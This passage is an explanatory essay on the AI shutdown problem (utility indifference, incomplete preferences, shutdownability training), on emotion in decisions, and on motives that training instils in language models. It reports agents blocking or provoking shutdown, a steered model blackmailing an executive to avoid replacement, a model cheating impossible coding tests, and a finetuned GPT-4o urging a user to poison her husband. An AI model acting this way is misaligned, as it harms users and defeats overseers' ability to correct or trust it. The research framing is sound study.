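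Armstrong's method is to compensate the agent. Suppose it expects a value of 10 if people leave it running and 2 if they shut it down. The designer adds the difference of 8 to the value of every outcome that involves shutdown:

new value after shutdown = old value − 2 + 10

The average value after shutdown is now 10, the same as before it. The addition doesn't change the agent's preferences among the shutdown outcomes. If a tidy shutdown was worth 3 and a messy one 1, they are now worth 11 and 9. The designer must be able to change the agent's values and calculate the two averages, but doesn't need to understand why the agent values what it does.

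Soares and colleagues proved that the compensation has to be set correctly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody will press the shutdown button, and the agent can give up 1 unit of utility to either block the button or trick somebody into pressing it.

| What the agent does | Nothing added | 8 added | 12 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Blocks the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
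| Gets somebody to press it | 1 | 9 | 13 |

The agent does best by blocking the button if nothing is added, and by getting somebody to press it if 12 is added. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers shut it down. Leaving the button alone is best only when the two payoffs are equal, or so close that the agent would lose more than it gained by interfering.

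Soares and colleagues think that penalizing an agent for blocking its shutdown button is generally a poor approach. An agent that still gains by staying on has a reason to look for a trick that the programmers' definition of "blocking" does not cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A good design would not give the agent an incentive to block the button.

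The timing of the compensation also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, in which the compensation matches what the agent expects once it has reached a situation with a working button. Such an agent may still prefer to avoid those situations, or to turn itself into an agent with no button. Armstrong's original version compares worlds that share a history up to the moment that decides whether shutdown happens. He recommended making that moment depend on something like a quantum measurement, so that the agent could not predict or change the odds.

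### Why an indifferent agent would let the button break

An agent that gains nothing by blocking the button also gains nothing by maintaining it. Suppose the wire to the button comes loose and reconnecting it would lower the agent's payoff by 1. The agent in the middle column of the table expects 10 whether or not the button works, so a repair would leave it with 9. It therefore won't reconnect the wire, though it also wouldn't cut a working one, because cutting takes effort.

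Soares and colleagues also wanted an agent that people could safely correct to tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell its programmers about them, and to ensure that any new agents it builds obey shutdown commands. They found that utility indifference gives the agent no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. If our agent wrote a helper program, for example, it would make no effort to give the helper a shutdown command. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) reports that none of the designs by Soares and colleagues meets the requirement about new agents, and that they considered the problem wide open.

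*Human Control* (2023) traces this to a lack of preparation. The method works if the agent can obey when the command comes, whatever it did earlier, but the agent has no reason to make sure it can. People would have to maintain the button themselves and watch what the agent builds, which gets harder as the agent does more of the building.

Later methods apply indifference to other problems. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways to make an agent behave as if an event could never happen, or switch from one reward to another without anticipating the change. In each case, the designer removes the agent's interest in one event and leaves the rest of its objective in place.

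### A lack of preference that survives a small improvement

A small change can also end exact indifference. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the tea if it comes with a biscuit. Similarly, an agent that values shutdown and survival equally will prefer survival if its prospects improve slightly and nobody recalculates the compensation for shutdown.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different kind of neutrality. A person choosing between a free week in the mountains and a free week by the sea might be unable to say that either is better. Adding £5 to the mountain week may not settle the choice, even though the person prefers the mountains with £5 to the mountains without it. If the person valued the two weeks exactly equally, the £5 would settle it.

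The person prefers the mountains with £5 to the mountains alone, but has no preference between either of these and the sea. No assignment of a single number to each option can represent this. The sea would need the same number as each mountain option, so the two mountain options would have the same number, even though the person prefers one to the other. Economists and philosophers call such preferences incomplete. When there is a gap of this kind between two options, neither is at least as good as the other, whereas under indifference each is at least as good as the other.

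Thornley would train agents to have a large gap of this kind. A trajectory is everything an agent does in one possible life, from its start until its shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however much better or worse one of them becomes. If it cared only about paperclips, it would prefer a ten-hour trajectory with 50 paperclips to one of the same length with 40, but it would have no preference between either of these and a one-hour trajectory with 3.

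Thornley counts an agent as preferring an option if it reliably chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random. An agent with no preference about how long it runs might therefore resist shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that an agent usually chooses between different probabilities of running for a shorter or longer time, not directly between the two. He proved that, under some further conditions, the agent will never give anything up to make one length of time more likely than another.

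Suppose an agent collects 4 coins if its life is short and 10 if it is long, with an even chance of each. For 1 coin, it can interfere with its overseer and raise the chance of a long life to 90%. An ordinary maximiser expects 7 coins if it does nothing and (0.1 × 3) + (0.9 × 9) = 8.4 if it interferes, so it interferes. The neutral agent compares only lives of the same length. Interfering gives it 3 coins instead of 4 in a short life and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it does not interfere.

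Researchers outside Thornley's group have also studied incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences. One of its conditions is that preferences about the machine's actions and preferences about shutting it down should not depend on each other.

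### What the training achieved

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Thornley, tried to train such agents by putting them in the same situation many times and shrinking the reward if they kept choosing lives of the same length. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best policy is to choose one at random. The reward also depends on how many coins the agent collects relative to the most it could have collected in a life of that length, so a long life does not earn more just by being long. An earlier paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, tested the method on very simple agents that moved around a grid.

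The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports results for two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training used 2,048 written problems with four options each, a good and a bad choice for a short life and a good and a bad choice for a long one. On new kinds of task, training lowered the probability of choosing a long option from 99.5% to 48.7% for Qwen and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama. Both models almost always avoided the bad options, so they had not begun to choose at random among all four.

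A harder test used 500 problems like the example with the overseer, in which interfering raises the expected score overall but lowers it for each length of life. The training had not included any problems with probabilities. After training, Qwen's average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of problems on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59% to about 1% for Qwen, and from 53% to about 0% for Llama.

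The researchers also checked whether the models had merely learned to avoid anything to do with shutdown. Qwen had not, since it still favoured influencing shutdown when this raised the score for every length of life, and was close to indifferent when doing so carried no penalty. Llama had partly learned this avoidance, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better in every case.

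These results are encouraging for a small amount of training. But the theory describes an agent that never gives up anything to influence its shutdown, and a probability of 0.23 or 0.30 is well above zero. The models were also answering multiple-choice questions and had no real power to resist. In an earlier experiment, where a smaller Llama model was told outright in the problems that it could influence a human overseer, training reduced the rate from 91% to 47%.

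The method also shares part of the weakness of utility indifference. In a discussion posted alongside the paper, one of the researchers accepted that the method does not rule out the agent creating other agents, if doing so helps no matter how long the agent lasts. Exact copies would be neutral too, and a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing. These are reasons to expect that people would notice in time, but they don't guarantee it.

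### What neutrality costs

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) thinks neutrality may require giving up too much. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, he compares a neutral agent to a man who reasons badly about his taxes. The man decides not to pay because he would be richer that way whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying keeps him out of jail. A neutral agent likewise ignores how its choices affect how long it will run.

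One of the grids that Cullen and colleagues used shows the size of the loss. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in the time it has, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and gets 4, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 51. The neutral agent would still get the maximum score for "usefulness", because the researchers compare its reward only with what it could have got in a run of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley has argued that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, but the team has not yet tested this.

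Thorstad also doubts that agents need to be neutral about shutdown. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request would give it new information, since people rarely shut down a useful machine without a reason. An agent that cared about human wishes would have a second reason to comply.

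This works only if the agent gives some weight to what people want. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that give it none, such as the one that cares only about paperclips. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still heed an urgent warning of catastrophe, just as his dog disobeys him but will not eat him. He is right that the usual arguments do not rule out an agent with this modest concern for people. But people bred dogs over many generations to live with them, and how much of this concern an AI has depends on its training.

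## What emotions do in decisions and whether machines need them

The agents described so far rank outcomes with numbers. People often rely on feelings instead, and a plan may appeal to them or make them uneasy before they know why. Some researchers have concluded that an intelligence without emotion would not work, whether it runs on a brain or a computer. But a process in a machine might guide decisions as emotions do without the machine feeling anything, so even if emotions are useful, machines may not need to feel them.

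### Interrupting one goal for another

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that human thinking is never entirely free of emotion and almost always serves several motives at once, while computer programs lacked both emotion and multiple motives. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, thought the complaint was fair. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he tried to show how a theory of thinking as information processing could account for both.

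Simon began with a system that can do only a few things at a time. It can serve many goals by taking them in turn, but it needs rules for when to move on. It might move on when it has reached a goal, when it has a good enough result, when it has spent too long, or when everything it tried has failed. Simon called the last two rules impatience and discouragement, though neither requires a feeling.

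Taking turns is too slow in an emergency. A person planning dinner while crossing a road has to react to an oncoming lorry before finishing the menu. Simon therefore added an interrupt system. Part of it monitors for urgent events while the main work continues, and can suspend that work when one occurs. The trigger may be a loud noise, a bodily need such as hunger, or a worrying memory. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion. In a person, an interruption also arouses the body and produces a feeling, which Simon assumed results from the arousal. He set out to explain only the change of goal.

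His account helps explain why a beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a practised cyclist can manage both and shows less emotion. It also helps explain why dealing with people tends to be more emotional than dealing with objects, since other people are the most active and unpredictable part of our surroundings.

Ordinary computers have long had interrupts. A laptop running low on power will interrupt its user, presumably without feeling alarm. Simon gives a good reason to think that a machine with several goals and limited attention must be interruptible, but no good reason to think that it must feel anything when interrupted.

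Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) grouped Simon's theory with others in which emotions arise from conflicts among goals, including the one in Sloman and Croucher's *Why robots will have emotions* (1981). Sloman and Croucher argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs quick and rather stupid alarms that can override its slower processes. These alarms make emotional states possible as a side effect. In the same way, a smoke alarm sensitive enough to catch every fire will sometimes go off because of toast, though the false alarms contribute nothing to fire safety. Despite their title, Sloman and Croucher did not argue that intelligence requires emotion, and Sloman (2004) complained in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that many readers had taken them to mean this.

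Sloman thinks much of the debate rests on the ambiguity of the word "emotion". If it covers every preference, intelligence trivially needs emotion, since an agent has to prefer something in order to choose. If it means one part of a mind disrupting another, he thinks intelligence doesn't need emotion, because disruption can interfere with sensible decisions. Sloman (1990) added in an online discussion, *Emotions*, that feeling an emotion requires further mechanisms by which a system monitors itself. Human nausea would also require a body or a simulation of one. But he thought an intelligence with almost no body could be excited by the prospect of a mathematical discovery and disappointed when the attempt failed.

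The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that the real question is "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions", a line that Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, traces to Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. Minsky's examples suggest that they can't, because he counted so much of ordinary thinking as emotion. In *16.1 Emotion*, a section of that book, he imagines a part of the mind called Work that needs to hold off another part called Sleep. Work can't switch on Anger directly, so it calls up a fantasy about a rival professor, and the resulting anger keeps the thinker awake. Minsky considered this as rational as using a stick to reach something.

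In an interview for the website Edge, Minsky described each emotional state as a different arrangement of mental resources. Fear, for example, biases the parts of the mind that select goals. *From Pain to Suffering*, a later chapter of his, points out that pleasure and pain both narrow attention, affect learning and give one goal priority over the rest. Smith objects that machines have no gut, hormones or immune system and so can't have feelings in any human sense. This is a reason to doubt that machines could feel anger, but they could still rearrange their resources as Minsky described.

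### Patients who reasoned well and chose badly

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to make decisions comes from neurologist Antonio Damasio's 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. His patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. According to *Antonio Damasio on Emotion and Reason* (Batista, 2011), they did well on tests of intelligence and critical thinking, but outside the laboratory they repeatedly made bad decisions or could not decide at all.

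One patient drove to Damasio's laboratory on an icy road. When a car ahead skidded, he stayed calm and avoided the panicked braking that had sent other drivers off the road. The next day, he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment. When Damasio finally suggested one of them, the patient accepted it at once. His lack of emotion helped on the ice, where the right action was simple and fear would have interfered, but it was a handicap when little depended on the choice and he needed some reason to stop thinking about it.

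Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When a choice turns out badly, the brain links that kind of choice with an unpleasant bodily state. The next time a similar option comes up, part of that state returns and steers the person away before they have reasoned about it.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested this with the Iowa gambling task, which they introduced in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1994). A player gets $2,000 in play money and takes cards one at a time from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card but also loses money on some.

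| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, adding up to $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, adding up to $250 | Win $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Win $250 |

Decks A and B look better at first because they pay twice as much per card. The player does not know the payoffs or that the game will end after 100 cards.

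In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave the task to ten healthy people and six patients. They measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, and paused the game now and then to ask players what they thought was going on. By about the tenth card, healthy players were sweating slightly before reaching for A or B. They started to avoid those decks before they could say why. Most had a hunch by about card 50, and by about card 80 seven of the ten could explain which decks were bad. The other three never could, but they still chose well.

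None of the patients sweated in anticipation. Three of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that unconscious signals from the body guide people's choices before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without those signals may not be enough to choose well.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) disputed the first of these conclusions in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*. They suspected that the original study's broad questions about what players knew and felt had missed much of what the players knew. They instead asked players to rate each deck, estimate its average result and say which one they would choose if they had to stick with it. Players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices, often quite early in the game. An unconscious signal was therefore not needed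 to explain those choices. But Maia and McClelland did not measure skin conductance, so their results do not rule out that such signals have an effect.

They also suggested that the patients may have found it difficult to give up an early preference. A successful player has to do this because decks A and B look good at first. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) tested a similar idea in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage in Humans*. They reordered the cards so that the large losses appeared early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people. This is strong evidence against the idea that the patients could not judge risky options at all. It is harder to explain why three patients in the 1997 experiment kept choosing decks they knew to be bad.

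Sloman points out that damage to the frontal lobes may weaken both emotion and decision-making because they rely on a shared mechanism, without either relying on the other. The damage therefore doesn't show that decisions need emotion. Even if Damasio is right about people, his patients are evidence only about human brains, and a machine may choose in a different way.

### The jobs emotion does and their machine counterparts

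Simon, Minsky and Damasio describe several functions that emotion has within a person. Emotions also help people communicate. Engineers already know how to build a counterpart to each of these functions.

| Job | Example in a person | Machine counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking options | One job offer seems exciting and another dull | An objective or a value function |
| Interrupting | Fear cuts short a conversation | An alarm that suspends the current task |
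| Learning from outcomes | Regret makes someone avoid a similar bargain | An update to stored values after a surprise |
| Signalling to others | An angry face warns of a fight | A warning light or message |

A value function estimates how much reward a system can expect in future from the situation it is in. It lets the system judge a step before it knows how things will end. Suppose that a robot looking for a charging point rates a corridor, s, at 2. It walks down the corridor, gets no reward on the way, and comes to a room, s′, that it rates at 10. It can now correct its estimate for the corridor with a standard rule, called temporal-difference learning:

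new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here the reward r is 0. The discount γ = 0.9 makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α = 0.5 controls how far the robot revises its estimate.

new V(s) = 2 + 0.5 × [0 + (0.9 × 10) − 2] = 2 + 3.5 = 5.5

The bracket equals 7, which is how far the new estimate exceeds the robot's earlier prediction. The robot raises the corridor's value halfway to the new estimate, making the corridor more attractive next time, even though the robot has not yet received a reward. If it finds the same room again, the value rises to 7.25, and with further visits the value approaches 9.

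This calculation has some connection with human emotion. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that the firing pattern of certain brain cells in monkeys is much like the quantity in the bracket. Robb Rutledge and colleagues (2014), in *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-being*, asked people playing a gambling game how happy they were. Their answers depended less on how much they had won than on whether recent results had beaten their expectations. This suggests that momentary happiness is closer to the surprise in the bracket than to the value.

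Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed emotions in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He recalled a man much like Damasio's patients, who could still speak well and solve puzzles after brain damage but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. When Patel asked what the equivalent of emotion would be in machine learning, Sutskever answered that it should be some kind of value function. But he thought no existing analogy was very good, because value functions played only a small part in how companies were then training their models. A model might work on a problem for a long time and learn only from whether its final answer was right. A value function could signal a mistake much sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece for nothing can tell that the move was bad before the game ends.

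The comparison works well for ranking and learning. It may even fit the patients better than Sutskever suggested. If their main difficulty was giving up an early preference, their brains may have had values but failed to update them properly. The comparison is weaker for other parts of emotion. Fear and disgust might both give an option a value of −5, but fear makes a person run and disgust makes them spit something out. A single number can't represent this difference, so a machine that needed both responses would need more than a value, perhaps something like the emotion representations that researchers have found in language models.

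Emotions also serve as signals, which need to be reliable to be useful. A blush is informative partly because it is hard to fake. A laptop's battery warning light is reliable because its designers connected it to the battery. A program that prints "I'm worried" gives useful information only if something inside it connects those words to a real problem.

### What Deep Blue did without

Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, is a clear case of high performance without emotion. It had no passion for chess or fear of losing, yet in May 1997 it beat Kasparov, then the world champion, by 3½ games to 2½. It could examine about 200 million positions a second and scored them by combining some 8,000 features, a much larger version of Wiener's weighted sum. Kasparov was plainly upset during the match and lost the last game in 19 moves.

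Deep Blue did have something like Simon's interrupt. *Deep Blue* (2002), by the machine's builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, explains that the machine normally stopped searching at a time target. If the score of its best move had dropped sharply, it could continue to a later limit, which they called the panic time. A human player who suddenly sees a threat might also think for longer, but Deep Blue did so because of a rule about scores.

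*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another online essay by Yudkowsky and Soares, extends the argument beyond chess. People often investigate things because they are curious and enjoy finding out. A machine could instead estimate what the information is worth. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a patch of discoloured soil hides something worth $100. Digging is worth $1 on average, so the machine should dig if it costs $0.50 but not $5. It could also raise its estimate if odd patches of soil turned out to hide useful things more often than it expected. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about boredom, that a machine can calculate when to try something new and when to stay with the best option it has found.

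These calculations are easy only if someone supplies the numbers. In chess, the rules define winning, the whole board is visible, and a program can practise against itself as often as its makers like. Deep Blue never had to decide whether chess was worth playing or whether to stop for an emergency, because people made those decisions for it. A machine that works in the wider world needs to guess quickly what deserves its attention, and it may learn to do this from experience, much as people learn their hunches. This is a reason to expect a capable general system to have functional emotions.

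Language models handle a far wider range of tasks than Deep Blue did, but they are a less clear counterexample. Their training text is full of emotion, so we can't assume they work without anything like it.

### Giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland thought that machines lacked something more basic than an alarm or a value function. Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI* summarise his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" as arguing that computers "don't give a damn". Haugeland used the example of a woman whose pet rat, frightened by a dog, ran up the leg of her jeans. To avoid crushing it, she "very sheepishly" lowered them in front of passers-by, who applauded. German has different words for sheepish meaning stupid and sheepish meaning bashful, so a translator has to see that she was embarrassed. Haugeland thought that only a being with a sense of self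 that can be hurt or compromised could understand embarrassment well enough to choose the right word.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* replies that a system could simulate this personal involvement without having it. Language models largely support this claim, since they can now translate such stories and explain their humor. *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025) defends a version of Haugeland's view in which understanding requires care and the capacity to take responsibility. Good translations alone would not refute this version, but it no longer predicts that a machine without care will translate badly.

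In the 2006 interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, Haugeland explained what he meant by giving a damn. A scientist has to care when theory and observation conflict, and must sometimes be prepared to give up the whole theory. People can also refuse a rule they have been given, whereas a computer runs whatever program has the highest priority. Any learning system responds when its predictions conflict with observation, so that response doesn't obviously require caring. Haugeland's stronger point is that someone has to decide which conflicts matter and when to abandon a goal.

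In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Damasio (2019) proposed a way to make things matter to a machine. Homeostasis is the process that keeps conditions in a living body, such as temperature, within safe limits. Man and Damasio would build robots from soft materials full of sensors and give them the task of keeping themselves in working order. Events would then be good or bad for the robot, and Man and Damasio think it might develop something equivalent to feelings. Such a robot would have the needs that Boden thought computers lacked.

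Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven (2022) tried a simple version of the idea in *Need is All You Need*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but made each network's learning rate depend on what it saw and how it classified it. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, especially to rapid changes. The result suggests that linking a system's performance to its own condition can be useful. It is not evidence of feeling, because the "need" was a setting in a program.

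Giving machines needs also creates a safety risk. A robot that must keep itself in working order has a built-in reason to avoid shutdown, a preference that Armstrong and Thornley have tried to remove. Man and Damasio hoped that linking a robot's feelings to those of others would make it behave well. That link would have to be reliable, since a robot that cared only about its own condition would still be indifferent to people.

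The mathematician David Spivak thinks the missing ingredient is care. In a passage that the computer scientist Terry Winograd quotes, Spivak and his colleague B. Scot Rousse write that caring is something people do, rather than a list of values they hold. Winograd's *What's up with AI* (2025) likewise presents care as the difference between humans and computers. Spivak's *Who cares about a computation?* (2026) defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it and staying faithful to that possibility beyond any particular goal or measurement.

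In his example, a computer looks after a patient and counts a detected heartbeat as success. It could succeed by playing a recording of a heartbeat while the patient died. A person who cared would see that the measurement no longer tracked the patient's life and would rush to check on the patient. This is Wiener's problem again. Engineers can reduce it by having the machine treat the heartbeat as only one piece of evidence about the patient's health and check it against others, but the designers still have to make the patient's health the machine's goal.

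Spivak accepts this and expects people will eventually build computers that care, but he thinks that tracking a problem, however accurately, would not be enough. The problem would have to bother the machine, and fixing the problem would have to be the easiest way to stop it from being bothered. Someone can silence a smoke alarm by taking out its battery, but a person who neglects a sick friend may wake at night worrying. Spivak thinks evolution made such signals hard to switch off because animals that could easily ignore them did not survive. He admits he does not know how to specify this for a machine.

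Spivak's requirement is demanding, but it describes a control system that cannot easily bypass its own alarm. He gives good reasons to think that feelings serve this function in animals, but no argument that only feelings could. He also warns that care is not the same as goodness, since people can care intensely about terrible projects.

The evidence is strongest for ranking, which every optimiser needs. A system also needs to learn from outcomes if its surroundings change in ways its designers did not foresee, and it needs interrupts if it has several goals, limited attention and urgent deadlines. It needs signalling only if it has to coordinate with others. Existing machines already do each of these jobs to some extent, and none of the arguments shows that any of the jobs requires feeling. Deep Blue is good evidence that a machine can perform a narrow task without feeling. There is no equally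 clear example for general intelligence, because the most general systems learned from people's writing and nobody can reliably test whether they feel anything.

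## What motives training puts into language models

Deep Blue's builders chose the features that their machine scored, so they could look up what it valued. Developers choose a language model's training text and rewards, but training sets its billions of connection strengths, and none of them has a label such as "concern for users", so nobody can look up what the model values. To find out whether a model is indifferent in any of the three senses, researchers have to observe what it does when they offer it choices, change what it believes, or alter its internal state.

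### What each stage of training rewards

Pre-training scores a network only on prediction. The usual penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. If p was 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if p was 0.05, it is 3.0. The rule is the same whether a character in the text thanks a neighbour or poisons him, so this objective gives human welfare no weight.

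The finished network isn't necessarily indifferent to people, because the motives that training produces can differ from the training objective, as they did in the maze with red doors. To predict human text, the network has to model people like David, who wrote the lukewarm reference. It learns how generous and vindictive people behave, and after this stage it can continue a document in either manner.

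Assistant training then favours one character, the Assistant, but developers can't prepare it for every situation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pre-training. For example, if developers never showed the Assistant how to react to an insult, the model could draw on the thousands of insulted characters in its training text.

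Reinforcement learning on tasks rewards whatever scores well. Suppose an automatic grader runs tests on a computer program. One model might write the program to help the user, and another might write it only to pass the tests. If both write the same code, they get the same reward, so the reward can't favour the first motive over the second. If faulty tests let a program pass without working, the reward favours the second motive.

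### Emotion concepts inside a model

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for functional emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "brooding", they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that its units pass to one another, as it processed the stories. They then subtracted the average activations over all the emotions from the average for the "desperate" stories, which left a pattern characteristic of desperation that they called an emotion vector.

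To test whether a pattern like this responds only to emotional words, the researchers used messages that differed only in a number. In one, a user mentions taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active as the dose rose to dangerous levels. The model was therefore responding to the meaning of the number, not only to emotional words.

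The researchers then altered the activations while the model worked, a technique known as steering:

new activations = old activations + (s × L × d)

Here d is the direction of the emotion vector, L is the typical size of the activations, and s is the strength of the push. A negative s suppresses the emotion concept.

To test the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and turned the 4,032 answers into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. The researchers then picked half of the activities and steered the model with the "blissful" vector as it read about them, which raised their ratings by 212 points on average. On the usual chess scale, that would raise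 an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points, which would reduce that chance from 50% to about 15%.

In another experiment, the model managed a fictional company's email under the name Alex. Alex learned from the messages that another AI was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers counted how often Alex tried to blackmail him.

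| Change to the model's activations (strength 0.05) | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |

Other emotions had less obvious effects. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Suppressing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the pleasantness of an emotion does not alone explain its effect.

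Desperation also led to cheating. The model was given seven programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. One required it to add 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in method could manage. It could pass by noticing that the numbers in the test lists rose in equal steps and using a formula that would give wrong answers for other lists. Across the seven tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly increased. The model's written reasoning often stayed composed as it cheated, so a reader looking for agitation would have missed the cause.

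These are functional emotions in the sense used here, because changing the internal state changes behaviour roughly as the emotion would in a person. They are less clearly motives, because a motive lasts and Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent mood belonging to the Assistant. The vectors tracked whichever emotion was most relevant to the next few words, no matter whose it was. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became active as the model read the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet, and only later as Alex considered its position. Such a state works more like one of Simon's interrupts than like a settled ambition, although the model can reactivate it by looking back at earlier text.

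The experiments are limited evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. Steering can push a network into states it rarely reaches on its own. The blackmail test also used an early version of the model that Anthropic never released, and the released version rarely behaves this way.

Sofroniew and colleagues also applied the same vectors to the model from before assistant training. It already had the patterns and most of the preferences. Assistant training made the model like unsafe and harmful tasks less. It also made states such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active just before the Assistant replied, and "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. This suggests that pre-training produced most of the patterns and that later training changed when the model used them.

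### Hostile answers from insecure code

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the next experiment, which began as a study of how much a model could report about its own training. Jan Betley and colleagues, many of them at the non-profit Truthful AI, took GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data pointed out the flaws.

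The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

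Indifference to people would not produce these answers. A model that gave human welfare no weight might still write flawed code because its training rewarded that, but it would gain nothing by telling a woman who asked about her marriage to poison her husband. That advice looks like the output of an optimiser that gives human welfare a negative weight.

The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues saw no such effect after training on secure code, or on the same kind of insecure code when the user had asked for it for educational purposes. A teacher who writes flawed code for a class is a different sort of person from a programmer who slips it to a client without warning. The persona account that Marks and colleagues set out explains the result by treating secretly harmful code as evidence about the Assistant's character,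 with training strengthening the traits that such a character would have.

OpenAI researchers found evidence for this account inside the models themselves. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) first showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as training it on bad code. So did reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The second result is striking because a reward is a single number and carries very little information about what kind of character to become. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the network already contains a representation of it.

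They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest represented what they called a toxic persona. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour in a model trained on insecure code.

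*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) investigates where such features come from. Steering single features in four openly available models produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The bad code or advice seems to have brought out hostility that the models had already learned from human writing about malice.

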